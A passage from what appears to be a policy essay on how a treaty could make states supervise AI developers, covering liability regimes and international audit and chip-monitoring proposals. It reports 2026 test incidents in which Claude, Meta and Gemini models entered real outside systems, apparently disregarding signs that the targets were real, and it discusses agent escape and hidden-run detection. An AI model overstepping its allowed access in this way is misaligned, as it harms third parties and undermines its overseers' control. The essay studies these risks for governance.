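The treaty should treat the two kinds of practice differently. It can set fixed rules where engineers know what works, and count any departure as a breach. Where they don't, it can only regulate how the state decides. The agency would have to consult independent experts, explain why it thought the evidence was good enough, and review its decision when a better method appeared. These rules would allow some bad decisions, but they would at least expose an agency that had never seriously considered the danger.

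### The 2026 security-test incidents

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 show how the standard might work. Developers often test whether a model can break into computers by letting it attack a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discusses four cases in which the company's Claude models entered real outside systems during such tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

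CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar incident. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported that Google had also confirmed one, in which its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies.

A diligent state would have treated these tests as a dangerous activity in their own right and covered them in the developer's licence before any took place. The most important condition would have been a test network with no route to the outside. Someone outside the test team would have had to confirm this immediately before each run, for instance by trying and failing to reach an outside address. The developer would also have needed an automatic alarm for any outgoing connection, and a person on duty with authority to stop the test.

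Isolating the machines would not have required new science, since people who study computer viruses do it routinely. An agency could therefore have insisted on it without waiting for agreement on best practice for AI. It would also have cost little compared with training the model.

It should not have accepted an instruction to the model as a safeguard. Telling a model that its surroundings are simulated may make matters worse if the isolation fails, because the model then has less reason to be careful with the systems it reaches. Anthropic found that its models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal anything. It judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning the models had not acted as the company intended.

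That part would have been much harder to regulate. The state could have required a preliminary test of whether a model stopped when it came across signs that its target was real. But nobody has agreed how often a model must stop to pass, or whether a model that stops in such a test would also stop in a real accident. Here the agency could only have been expected to ask for the evidence and give reasons for its decision.

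After the first incident, the state should have suspended similar tests at that developer until an independent engineer had confirmed that the network was isolated. It should have made sure the developer kept all its records and warned the owners of the affected systems. If any owners were in another country, the state should have told that country's government. It should also have warned every other licensed developer and told them to search their records for similar cases, since any developer could make a mistake in setting up a network.

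Current law requires much less. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. An intrusion that hurts nobody may not count as a critical safety incident unless it meets another part of the definition, for example because the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. The companies did disclose these incidents, but a regulator shouldn't have to depend on that.

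Whether a state had breached the standard would depend on what it had done before the accident. A state that had required isolated networks and inspected them properly would have met its duty, even if an engineer's mistake then led to the intrusion. One that had written the rule but never checked compliance would probably be in breach. The United States had no statute requiring developers to isolate such tests, so it would have failed the first row of the table.

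The date of each incident would also matter, because diligence depends on what a state knew at the time. A regulator might be excused for not anticipating the first case, although a bad network connection is not an unusual failure. After Anthropic began disclosing its incidents on 30 July, no regulator could offer that excuse for a later test. The dates on which Meta and Google confirmed their incidents don't show whether those incidents came before or after that disclosure, because a company may discover an intrusion long after it happens.

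Government testers can have such accidents too, as the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations showed. The institute is part of the British government, so if one of its tests damaged a computer in France, the test would be Britain's own act, and Britain could not answer that it had supervised a private company with due diligence. A treaty that obliges states to test dangerous models should therefore hold government laboratories to safety rules at least as strict as those for developers.

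## Could states be made to pay for harm their AI developers cause?

Under the seabed model, a state that supervises a developer diligently owes nothing if an accident happens anyway. Foreign victims would then depend on the developer for compensation, and it might not have enough money. Space law avoids this problem for accidents on the ground by making the launching state pay even if it was careful.

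### What the Liability Convention promises

Under the Liability Convention, officially the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a launching state is "absolutely liable" if its space object does damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, so the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the object damages another country's satellite in orbit, the launching state pays only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. Lawyers usually explain the difference by saying that satellite operators, unlike people on the ground, have accepted the risks of spaceflight.

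Many foreign victims of an AI accident would be like people on the ground hit by a falling satellite, because they never accepted the risk. For example, an AI agent might escape from a test abroad and break into an electricity company's network. A foreign business that accepted some risk by choosing to use the model is closer to a satellite operator.

The convention sets no upper limit on compensation, which must restore victims to the position they would have been in without the damage. The launching state can reduce what it owes only to the extent that the claimant's side caused the damage deliberately or through gross negligence. The victims' government normally has a year to claim through diplomatic channels, and the victims don't have to sue in the launching state's courts first. If the two governments can't settle within a year, either can demand a three-member commission. The commission's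 award is binding only if both governments have agreed to be bound. Otherwise, they only have to consider it in good faith.

The convention doesn't cover the launching state's own nationals. In 2024 a piece of discarded equipment from the International Space Station went through the roof of a house in Florida, and the family had to claim from NASA under American law. Americans harmed by an American developer's model would likewise have to rely on domestic law.

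The convention also defines damage as death, injury, ill health, or lost or damaged property. An AI agent that shut down a company's computers for a week without breaking anything might not have caused "damage" in this sense. An AI treaty would therefore have to define damage to include lost data and interrupted business.

### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. It scattered radioactive debris over parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan, and some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Canadian soldiers and nuclear officials searched for the debris until October.

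The operation cost Canada nearly C$14 million, but Canada sought only C$6,041,174.70 in its statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. It also didn't ask for interest or the roughly $3 million that the United States had spent helping. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of the total cost. The settlement did not expressly acknowledge liability.

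Canada had unusually good evidence. The Soviet Union had reported the launch to the UN, one fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted the debris was theirs. The settlement still took more than three years. Because the case never reached a commission, nobody ruled on whether radioactive debris on Canada's land was "damage to property", as Canada argued, or whether Canada could recover the cost of searching for more debris.

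Lawyers usually describe the Cosmos 954 claim as the only formal claim under the convention. When the American space station Skylab fell on Australia in 1979, NASA's chief lawyer promised to pay for any damage that a claimant could trace to it, but Schwartz and Berlin found no reports of such damage, and Australia made no claim. Cosmos 954 shows that a superpower may pay a rival when the facts are plain and the sum is small, but it is poor evidence of how a government would respond to a claim for billions.

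### How states pass the cost on

A state that pays for harm can recover some of the money from the company. British satellite operators indemnify their government, and the limit has usually been €60 million for an ordinary mission. In the United States, the FAA estimates the largest loss that a launch could plausibly cause, ignoring outcomes with a probability below about one in ten million. The company must insure against that loss, up to $500 million. Under a scheme dating from 1988, the government may cover claims above the insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion at 1989 prices, if Congress provides the money.

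Governments cap companies' liability partly to encourage commercial spaceflight, as *International Liability for Damage* notes. But the convention sets no cap on the state's own liability, so taxpayers bear the largest losses.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, doubts that it would be fair for states to pay for harm caused by AI. Governments accepted some of the risk of vaccines because the public badly needed them, but private companies develop most AI for profit. If the state paid for their accidents, the public would bear the losses while the companies kept the gains and had less reason to be careful. A treaty that made states pay should therefore require them to recover as much as they can from the developer.

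### When a seabed sponsor pays

In its 2011 opinion, ITLOS rejected liability without fault for sponsoring states. Even a negligent state owes compensation only if the claimant proves that the state's negligence caused the damage.

Suppose Nauru never inspected NORI's ship, and a pipe burst because of a flaw that no inspector could have found. Nauru would have broken its duty of due diligence, but it would owe nothing for the spill. If an inspector would have found the flaw, Nauru could owe compensation for all the damage, less whatever NORI had already paid.

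Some governments argued that a sponsor should cover whatever its company couldn't pay, even if the sponsor had done nothing wrong. The judges found no basis for this in the convention. They accepted that some damage might therefore go uncompensated, and suggested that the Seabed Authority consider setting up a trust fund. The Authority's draft mining rules provide for a compensation fund.

### One accident under each rule

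Suppose a developer in State A is testing an AI agent when the agent escapes the test network and gets into the control systems of State B's electricity grid. Transformers burn out, and the damage comes to $10 billion. The developer can pay only $1 billion, including insurance. State A had licensed the developer and inspected it diligently, and nobody disputes that the agent caused the damage.

Under the space rule for damage on the ground, State A owes the full $10 billion. It can get $1 billion back from the developer, and its taxpayers pay the other $9 billion. But if State A settled by paying the same share of the claim as the Soviet Union did, the victims would get about $5 billion.

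Under the seabed rule, the developer pays its $1 billion, State A pays nothing, and the victims never recover the other $9 billion. State A would owe that $9 billion if it had neglected its inspections and State B could prove that a proper inspection would have prevented the accident.

Nuclear treaties offer another approach. They make a reactor's operator liable without proof of fault and direct all claims to the operator, even if a supplier was to blame. In return, they let states limit how much the operator owes. According to Tran, the Paris Convention and its Brussels supplement provide at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from the member states together. Under the same scheme, counting a euro as a dollar, State B's victims would get $1.5 billion. If State A kept to the minimum, the developer would pay only $700 million,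 although it could afford more.

America's Price-Anderson Act of 1957 raises far more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes its three layers: about $500 million from ordinary insurers, about $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, and government money beyond that. The first two layers would cover the $10 billion. More than 90 American reactors share the industry's layer, so even the full $13 billion would cost only about $140 million per reactor. But if five frontier developers had to share the $9.5 billion left after the insurers' $500 million, each would owe $1.9 billion, nearly twice what the developer in the example can pay.

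| Rule | Victims receive | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| No-fault state liability | $10 billion | Developer $1 billion, State A $9 billion |
| Fault-based liability, State A diligent | $1 billion | Developer |
| Fault-based liability, State A's neglect proved to be the cause | $10 billion | Developer $1 billion, State A $9 billion |
| Pool with the European nuclear minimums | $1.5 billion | Developer $0.7 billion, State A $0.5 billion, all member states $0.3 billion |
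| Pool with the American nuclear limits | $10 billion, if every developer can pay its share | Insurers $0.5 billion, all developers $9.5 billion |

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that a cap on compensation does not limit the damage. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident has passed 10 trillion yen, many times the European total.

### The nuclear proposal for AI

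In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes using the nuclear model for frontier developers. The proposal concerns what developers owe under national law, rather than what states owe each other. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, for any event that caused a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Its liability would be capped well above what it could pay from its own assets, and it would have to buy insurance.

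Trout expects the insurance to make developers more careful. A company that underestimates the danger would get a definite bill every year instead of a possible one in the distant future. Insurers would also inspect their customers, as they do in the nuclear industry. American nuclear operators that belong to a mutual insurer (one owned by its customers) must also join an institute that inspects their plants. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the chief executive's removal.

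A year later, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout partly changed his mind. He estimates that a single company can insure itself commercially for at most about $20 billion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much themselves, though many AI startups could not. He no longer thinks that inability to pay is the main reason developers take too little care. He puts more weight on the race for customers, founders' overconfidence, and competitors' ability to benefit from a company's safety research without paying for it. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

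That is only a hunch, but if it is right, a larger bill would not do much by itself. Insurance would help mostly through inspections, which insurers are not yet ready to do well. Trout and Koyejo's group report that insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. They think cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers cooperate on shared data and standards. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea. His group also identifies a serious obstacle. Three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one model could produce claims from thousands of businesses at once.

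### Tracing the damage to a model

Nobody disputed the cause in the example, but in a real case State B might have trouble proving that an AI agent was involved, let alone which company's agent it was.

Trout and colleagues describe how an investigation might work. Investigators would use logs to reconstruct what the agent had read, which tools it had used and what it had decided at each step. They could then give the same prompts to the underlying model without the software that another company had built around it, to see whether the model or the software was at fault. This could fail if, for instance, a hostile instruction on a web page had diverted the agent and the page had since changed. Investigators might also want to examine the model's internal processing, but researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are, and developers would be reluctant to give outsiders the necessary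 access.

Much of the evidence would be in State A, which would have to pay if that evidence showed that the model was responsible. Canada could pick up pieces of Cosmos 954 from its own territory, but State B would have to ask for the developer's logs. An AI treaty should therefore require developers to keep their logs, and let a commission presume that the model caused the damage if State A failed to hand them over. Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold from 9 December 2026, a court similarly presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't disclose evidence it was ordered to produce.

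The seabed rule would require State B to prove a second link, between State A's poor supervision and the accident. This link would often be harder to prove, because experts who disagree on how to test a model can't easily say what a better test would have found.

### Criminals and open weights

The Liability Convention has no exception for sabotage by outsiders. If a hacker crashed a satellite into a town, the launching state would still have to pay. Tran notes that under the nuclear conventions, an operator also remains liable after a terrorist attack, because the operator is responsible for guarding the plant.

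Kierans and colleagues cite the rule that nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if security was inadequate. They conclude that AI companies should remain responsible when other people misuse their systems, which goes further than the nuclear rule because it doesn't depend on poor security. It is also a much heavier burden for a company with millions of customers, some of them criminals, than for a power station, which doesn't supply uranium to the public. The United States would not sign an agreement that required it to compensate every foreigner swindled with the help of an American model.

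A treaty could make a state liable, even if it was not at fault, for harm a model causes without anyone directing it to, and for harm thieves cause with stolen weights. If a customer caused the harm by misusing the model, the state would pay only if it had let the developer operate without the safeguards its licence required.

Liability is harder to assign for open-weight models, because the developer can't control the copies. Under space law, a state remains liable for an object it can no longer control, as the Soviet Union was for the satellite Cosmos 954. By analogy, a state that allowed a developer to publish its weights would be liable for harm the copies caused. But other people can change a model considerably after its release. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company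 is probably liable, but the law on the original developer's share is unsettled. If the company alone is liable, it may be too small to compensate the victims.

The state that permitted an open model's publication could be liable for dangers already present in the original, and the state where someone added a new danger could be liable for that. Investigators could test whether the original had a given danger more easily than with a closed model, since anyone can download it. It might be much harder to find out which model a criminal had used, because a private computer may keep no logs.

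### Small losses and irreparable ones

If an AI system cost ten million people $1,000 each, the total would again be $10 billion, but hardly any of them would sue a foreign company over $1,000. Their government could make a single claim for all of them, which is an advantage of liability between states.

This works only for losses that someone can count and trace. Tran also discusses bias and the decline of reliable information, which build up slowly and have many causes. A commission could not sensibly put a price on State A's share of them, so a treaty should leave them out. For some injuries, the treaty would still need a longer time limit than the Liability Convention's one year. The amended Paris Convention allows thirty years for personal injury claims, because radiation can take decades to cause disease.

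At the other extreme, a state might not be able to pay. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 caused more than $10 trillion in health losses in the United States alone, more than the federal government spends in a year. No government could compensate the world if someone used AI to start a comparable pandemic, and after human extinction nobody would be left to claim compensation.

Trout's 2025 article argues that precautions against insurable disasters should also reduce the risk of uninsurable ones, to the extent that the two are correlated. That is plausible for a badly isolated test network, which could cause a small accident or a very large one. It is less convincing for a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape human control, because there might be no smaller accidents to learn from.

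Trout has also suggested that governments charge developers in advance for uninsurable risks, which would work as a tax on those risks. A treaty could similarly make states pay into a fund for each frontier model they license, with higher charges for riskier models. This would give states a reason to be careful even about disasters they could never pay for. But whoever set the charges would largely be guessing about the worst risks.

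### Would liability make states more careful?

Suppose the accident in the example has a 1% chance of happening each year, and better supervision would halve it. Under no-fault liability, State A's expected cost is 1% of $9 billion, or $90 million a year. Better supervision would save it $45 million a year, so it should be willing to spend up to that much, which would pay for many inspections. If State B could prove its case only half the time, the saving would fall to $22.5 million.

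Under fault-based liability, State A can avoid paying anything by meeting the standard of due diligence. This gives it a strong reason to meet the standard, provided a commission can tell whether it has, but no financial reason to exceed it. No-fault liability is therefore more useful where nobody yet knows what good supervision involves, as with tests of whether a model would try to escape human control.

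The calculation assumes that governments think like careful insurers. The officials who grant a licence will probably have left office before any compensation is due, and taxpayers will pay it. A government that expects AI to be worth trillions of dollars, or to decide a contest with a rival, won't change its policy over $90 million a year.

A state might also refuse to sign a treaty that made it liable. Nauru agreed to sponsor NORI, a seabed mining company, on the assumption that it could limit its liability by taking certain steps, according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature's *Written Statement* in the 2011 proceedings. The United States and the Soviet Union did accept unlimited liability for space accidents in 1972, but they could expect most accidents to be small.

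Climate change is a more discouraging precedent. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they stated in the accompanying decision that the agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. In 2022 they agreed instead to set up a fund for poorer countries, with voluntary contributions. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement on AI liability difficult, and thinks the rivalry could encourage states to let other countries bear the costs of accidents.

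Countries without frontier developers could get some protection from an AI treaty even if the AI powers didn't join. Under a 1992 treaty on oil pollution, member states must require large oil tankers using their ports to carry insurance, wherever the ships are registered. Members of an AI treaty could likewise refuse to let a developer sell to their citizens unless it had insurance that foreign victims could claim on. This would do little about a developer that used its most dangerous model only internally.

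The most worrying objection is that liability could make states less honest. Trout and colleagues report that in cyber insurance, fear of liability leads companies to hide investigation findings that could help others avoid the same accident. A government facing a $9 billion claim would have a similar reason to keep quiet about an escaped agent when other countries most needed a warning.

A limit on no-fault liability could make the treaty easier to sign and give a state something to lose by hiding evidence. A state would lose the limit if its poor supervision had caused the accident, or if it had concealed the accident or withheld the logs. Under one possible limit, the developer would pay the first $1 billion, the other licensed developers the next $4 billion, and the licensing state up to $5 billion more without proof of fault. The victims in the earlier example would still get the full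 $10 billion, but State A would pay $5 billion of it instead of $9 billion. Chinese and American companies would probably refuse to insure each other, so each country might need its own pool, and a country with only one or two developers would have to put in more public money.

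## Who would check that states supervise their developers?

A treaty can set a standard of supervision and make states pay for harm, but other governments also need a way to find out whether a state is meeting that standard. Space law gives them almost no way to do this. Seabed law has an international body with real powers, but it uses them mainly on mining companies rather than on states.

### What the space and seabed bodies can check

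Under the Registration Convention, a state tells the UN Secretary-General when and where it launched an object, along with the object's basic orbit and general function. Nobody at the UN asks whether the state examined the operator before licensing it. The entries can also be very vague. For example, the United States has registered reconnaissance satellites under a stock description that mentions weather and communications.

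Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires a state to consult other states before it carries out an activity if it has reason to believe the activity could seriously interfere with theirs. But each state judges for itself whether that is the case. In 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile without consulting anyone first, and left thousands of pieces of debris in orbit.

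The International Seabed Authority offers more protection against a careless state. If Nauru approved NORI's plans without reading them, the Authority's experts would still review them, and its inspectors could examine the mining equipment. But the Authority doesn't audit Nauru's regulator. It collects sponsoring states' laws without certifying that they are adequate, and its main legal recourse against a negligent sponsor is to bring a case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber.

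An AI treaty would need more international checking of states than space law provides. Foreign governments can find large data centres from outside, but they can't read a developer's logs or test an unreleased model. If a state licensed a dangerous model after superficial tests, other governments would probably find out only after an accident, and the state might hide the accident to avoid paying compensation. But copying the Seabed Authority in full would require international officials to approve every large training run. The published proposals range from auditing national regulators to taking over much of their job.

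### Auditing the regulators

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. They based it on three existing bodies:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground a plane, but the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards.
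- The International Maritime Organization audits states in a similar way. Other countries may detain ships from a state that fails, or refuse them entry to port.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, also judges whether a state's laws work in practice. It assesses 11 outcomes and publishes lists of countries with weak controls.

In the AI version, national regulators would license AI companies, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP. On the assumptions used earlier, 1,000 H100s could do that much computation in about a month. International auditors would check that each state had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them. To judge whether a state met the minimum standard of due diligence, they could read a sample of its licences, the test results behind them and the regulator's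 record of penalties.

A state that failed would lose its certificate. Members would then refuse to import products made with its AI, and could also stop selling it AI chips. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring members to write these restrictions into their own laws to keep their certificates.

That condition is the cleverest part of the plan because the penalty would apply by default. Governments are often reluctant to punish a trading partner, and each hopes that another will do it. Under this plan, a government that wanted to be lenient would have to persuade the others to change the rules. The plan could therefore supply the penalty that made strictness worthwhile in the two-state example. But, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge, the departure of one important market could set off a chain of others.

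States without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for them, though they would still have to impose any penalties themselves. ICAO gives similar help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until ICAO considered a serious safety concern resolved. The European Union still kept its ban on Kyrgyz airlines. Members of an AI scheme would probably also want to make their own judgments, regardless of the certificate.

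An auditor who reads a regulator's files learns only what the regulator knows and chooses to show. The United States generally does well in ICAO's audits. Yet its aviation regulator left much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and most other countries accepted its approval of the plane. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests could also do well in an audit, even if those tests missed serious dangers.

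The import ban would also be hard to apply. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods, and companies now use AI so widely that almost any product might involve a model from an uncertified state. Members could more easily block access to the models themselves, but if the United States lost its certificate, they would have to cut off models that their own companies depend on. FATF has faced a similar difficulty with Russia, another powerful country. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist the country despite Ukraine's request.

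### Inspecting companies as well

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would harmonize national rules, monitor compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. The auditors proposed by Trager and colleagues would examine the regulator. Belfield's agency would also examine particular companies and data centres, which he regards as a difference of degree.

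He would build the agency in five phases. National AI safety institutes would first test frontier models, then share their methods and results. At international summits, governments would turn the best methods into common safeguards. The agency would then compare what companies publish with national rules and independent findings, and try out remote monitoring. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres only in the last phase.

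One form of remote monitoring would involve sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip that should be idle didn't return a solution in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The solution would reveal nothing about the chip's work. Inspectors could later check a random sample of chips to make sure nobody had tampered with the monitoring.

This would give other states some protection if a national regulator overlooked an undeclared run or helped to hide it. It would help less if the regulator knew of a run but tested the model badly. To guard against that, the agency would need to test models itself, which Belfield thinks states might eventually allow.

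A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let states import advanced chips only if they met the agency's standards. Stockpiling wouldn't protect a country for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. Losing access to imports would be a serious threat to a Gulf state that buys all its chips abroad. But the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips, would have little to fear, and China already faces export controls and is building large clusters with its own chips.

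Belfield thought the agency was more likely to consist of American allies, without China, partly because of fears of espionage. Such an agency could assure Canada that Britain was supervising its developers, but it would not tell either country whether China was supervising its own.

The first two phases have partly happened. The safety institutes' network still exists, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, but it has no power to inspect its members. Belfield points out that the IAEA also started small. Its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its standard inspection agreement came more than a decade after its founding in 1957. Developers now release important models every few months, so that pace would be far too slow for AI.

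### International control of chips and training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would leave national regulators much less to decide. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until it is safe to do so. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require an international coalition to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, took almost six times the 10²⁴ limit.

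To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. Under the earlier assumptions, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms would let people build dangerous models with fewer chips.

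An Executive Council would govern the coalition. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and either country could veto the decisions of the coalition's technical body. The technical body's director could lower a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Any treaty with compute thresholds could use such a power, since a conference of all the parties might take years to agree on a new threshold.

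A careless national regulator would matter less under this plan because it would have fewer decisions to make, but a superpower that cheated would still be a problem. The Council would have to approve "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, and it acts only by consensus, so either member could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours.

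Scher and colleagues also rely on each superpower's own satellites and intelligence agencies, as Cold War arms control did. That may be realistic for the United States and China, but it would give little assurance to countries such as Brazil or Kenya, which would have to trust what the superpowers told them.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the plan would also require America to give up its lead, that it could leak sensitive information, and that there is no political will for it yet. A treaty that only required licences wouldn't need the plan's ban or research restrictions, but it could still use its chip tracking.

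| | What the international body checks | What happens to a state that supervises badly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators | It loses its certificate and some of its trade with members | Auditors depend on what the regulator knows and shows them |
| Belfield | National rules, companies and data centres | It loses access to advanced chips | States that make their own chips have little to fear |
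| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training runs and research | The coalition makes the main decisions itself and can impose sanctions | Either superpower could block an inspection |

### A register of training runs

A register would be a much smaller step, and states could adopt it with any of these designs. Scher and colleagues' draft would require each party to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it begins. A licensing treaty could require reports only for runs above its own, higher threshold.

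Each entry could name the developer, the lead state that licensed the run, the states hosting the computers, the planned start date and the expected number of operations. The lead state would update the entry when the run ended or the developer moved the weights to another country. The Registration Convention requires details only "as soon as practicable", which in practice means after launch. For AI, the entry should be made before the run starts, so that other states can ask questions beforehand.

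A register would make one kind of failure easy to prove, though it wouldn't show whether a state had supervised a run well. If other governments discovered a large run that wasn't on the register, they would know that the responsible state had either missed it or failed to report it, without having to argue about the quality of the state's tests. Governments could also compare the register with records of who owns the chips. If a developer had enough chips for ten large runs and its state had registered only one, they could ask what the rest were being used for. The developer might well be using them for something innocent, such as serving customers.

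Belfield thinks a register of chips could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That list would leave out Chinese manufacturers, so China would have to report their chips separately.

Companies would object that competitors could use a start date and a number of operations to work out when to expect the next model and how large it will be. The public version could therefore give only broad ranges, with the exact figures going to a small international staff.

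### Secrets and vetoes

Secrecy is a more serious problem for inspections. A nuclear inspector who measures a stock of uranium learns little about how to build a better reactor. An AI inspector who learned how a company had cut its training compute by 90% could take a valuable method home. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. For this reason, they would have national regulators, rather than international staff, deal with the leading companies.

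But staff who set compute thresholds also need to know how efficient the best methods have become. A government whose leading developer had just found a tenfold improvement would probably keep it secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that such a government could recommend a lower threshold without giving the technical reason, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. Rivals might then suspect that the recommendation was meant to slow them down.

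Their organization would also cover only civilian AI. They argue that military agreements will take longer and that civilian rules could make them easier to reach. But a government that wanted to avoid an audit could move a training run into a defence programme, where the auditors would have no authority.

Powerful states will want a say over any body that can judge them. The IAEA reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and an AI body could do the same for the leading AI states. That might persuade them to join, but it would also make them harder to penalize. Letting auditors publish their findings without a board vote would partly solve this. The United States or China could then block sanctions but not a critical report, and other countries could use the report to decide whether to keep buying AI from the country it criticized.

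### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Scholars attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tensions, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. One of the works concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

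Belfield's agency could easily provoke the same reaction, since Beijing would see a group of American allies deciding who may buy advanced chips. Scher and colleagues' plan is less open to this objection because it gives China the same veto as the United States. Hatz reports an argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI.

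Critics of the comparison stress that AI has many ordinary uses, that private companies lead its development, and that it is digital and hard to detect. On the last point, Belfield replies that a model may be only a file, but training one takes enormous, conspicuous machinery. That reply was stronger in 2024 than after December 2026, when Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

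Another criticism is that states disagree about how dangerous AI is. Belfield hoped that tests of new models would settle some of this disagreement, and in 2026 accidents during such tests helped persuade some governments. Hatz defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that governments can also learn from it which nuclear policies would not work for AI.

### Where governments stand

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. It cites AI systems that had recently gained unauthorized access to real computers. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and enable verification. The institution would also convene states when AI crossed certain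 capability thresholds. This would improve on Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty, because consultation would depend on an agreed threshold rather than one state's own judgment.

A day later the number of signatories had reached 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Britain's prime minister did say that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that the EU would keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax".

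Britain, France and Japan signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also known as the Paris Call, on 9 November. The text on the Dutch government's website lists nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The developers among them promised to build in ways to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But the declaration leaves oversight to "competent national authorities" and creates no body to check them. It provides only for exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for sharing information about incidents would help.

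Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

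An auditor of states would need those baselines and methods. In these reports, however, Guterres doesn't say who would do the auditing or what would happen to a state that failed the audit. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue, but neither can inspect a regulator. The Dialogue's July meeting in Geneva was the first devoted to AI governance for all UN members, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

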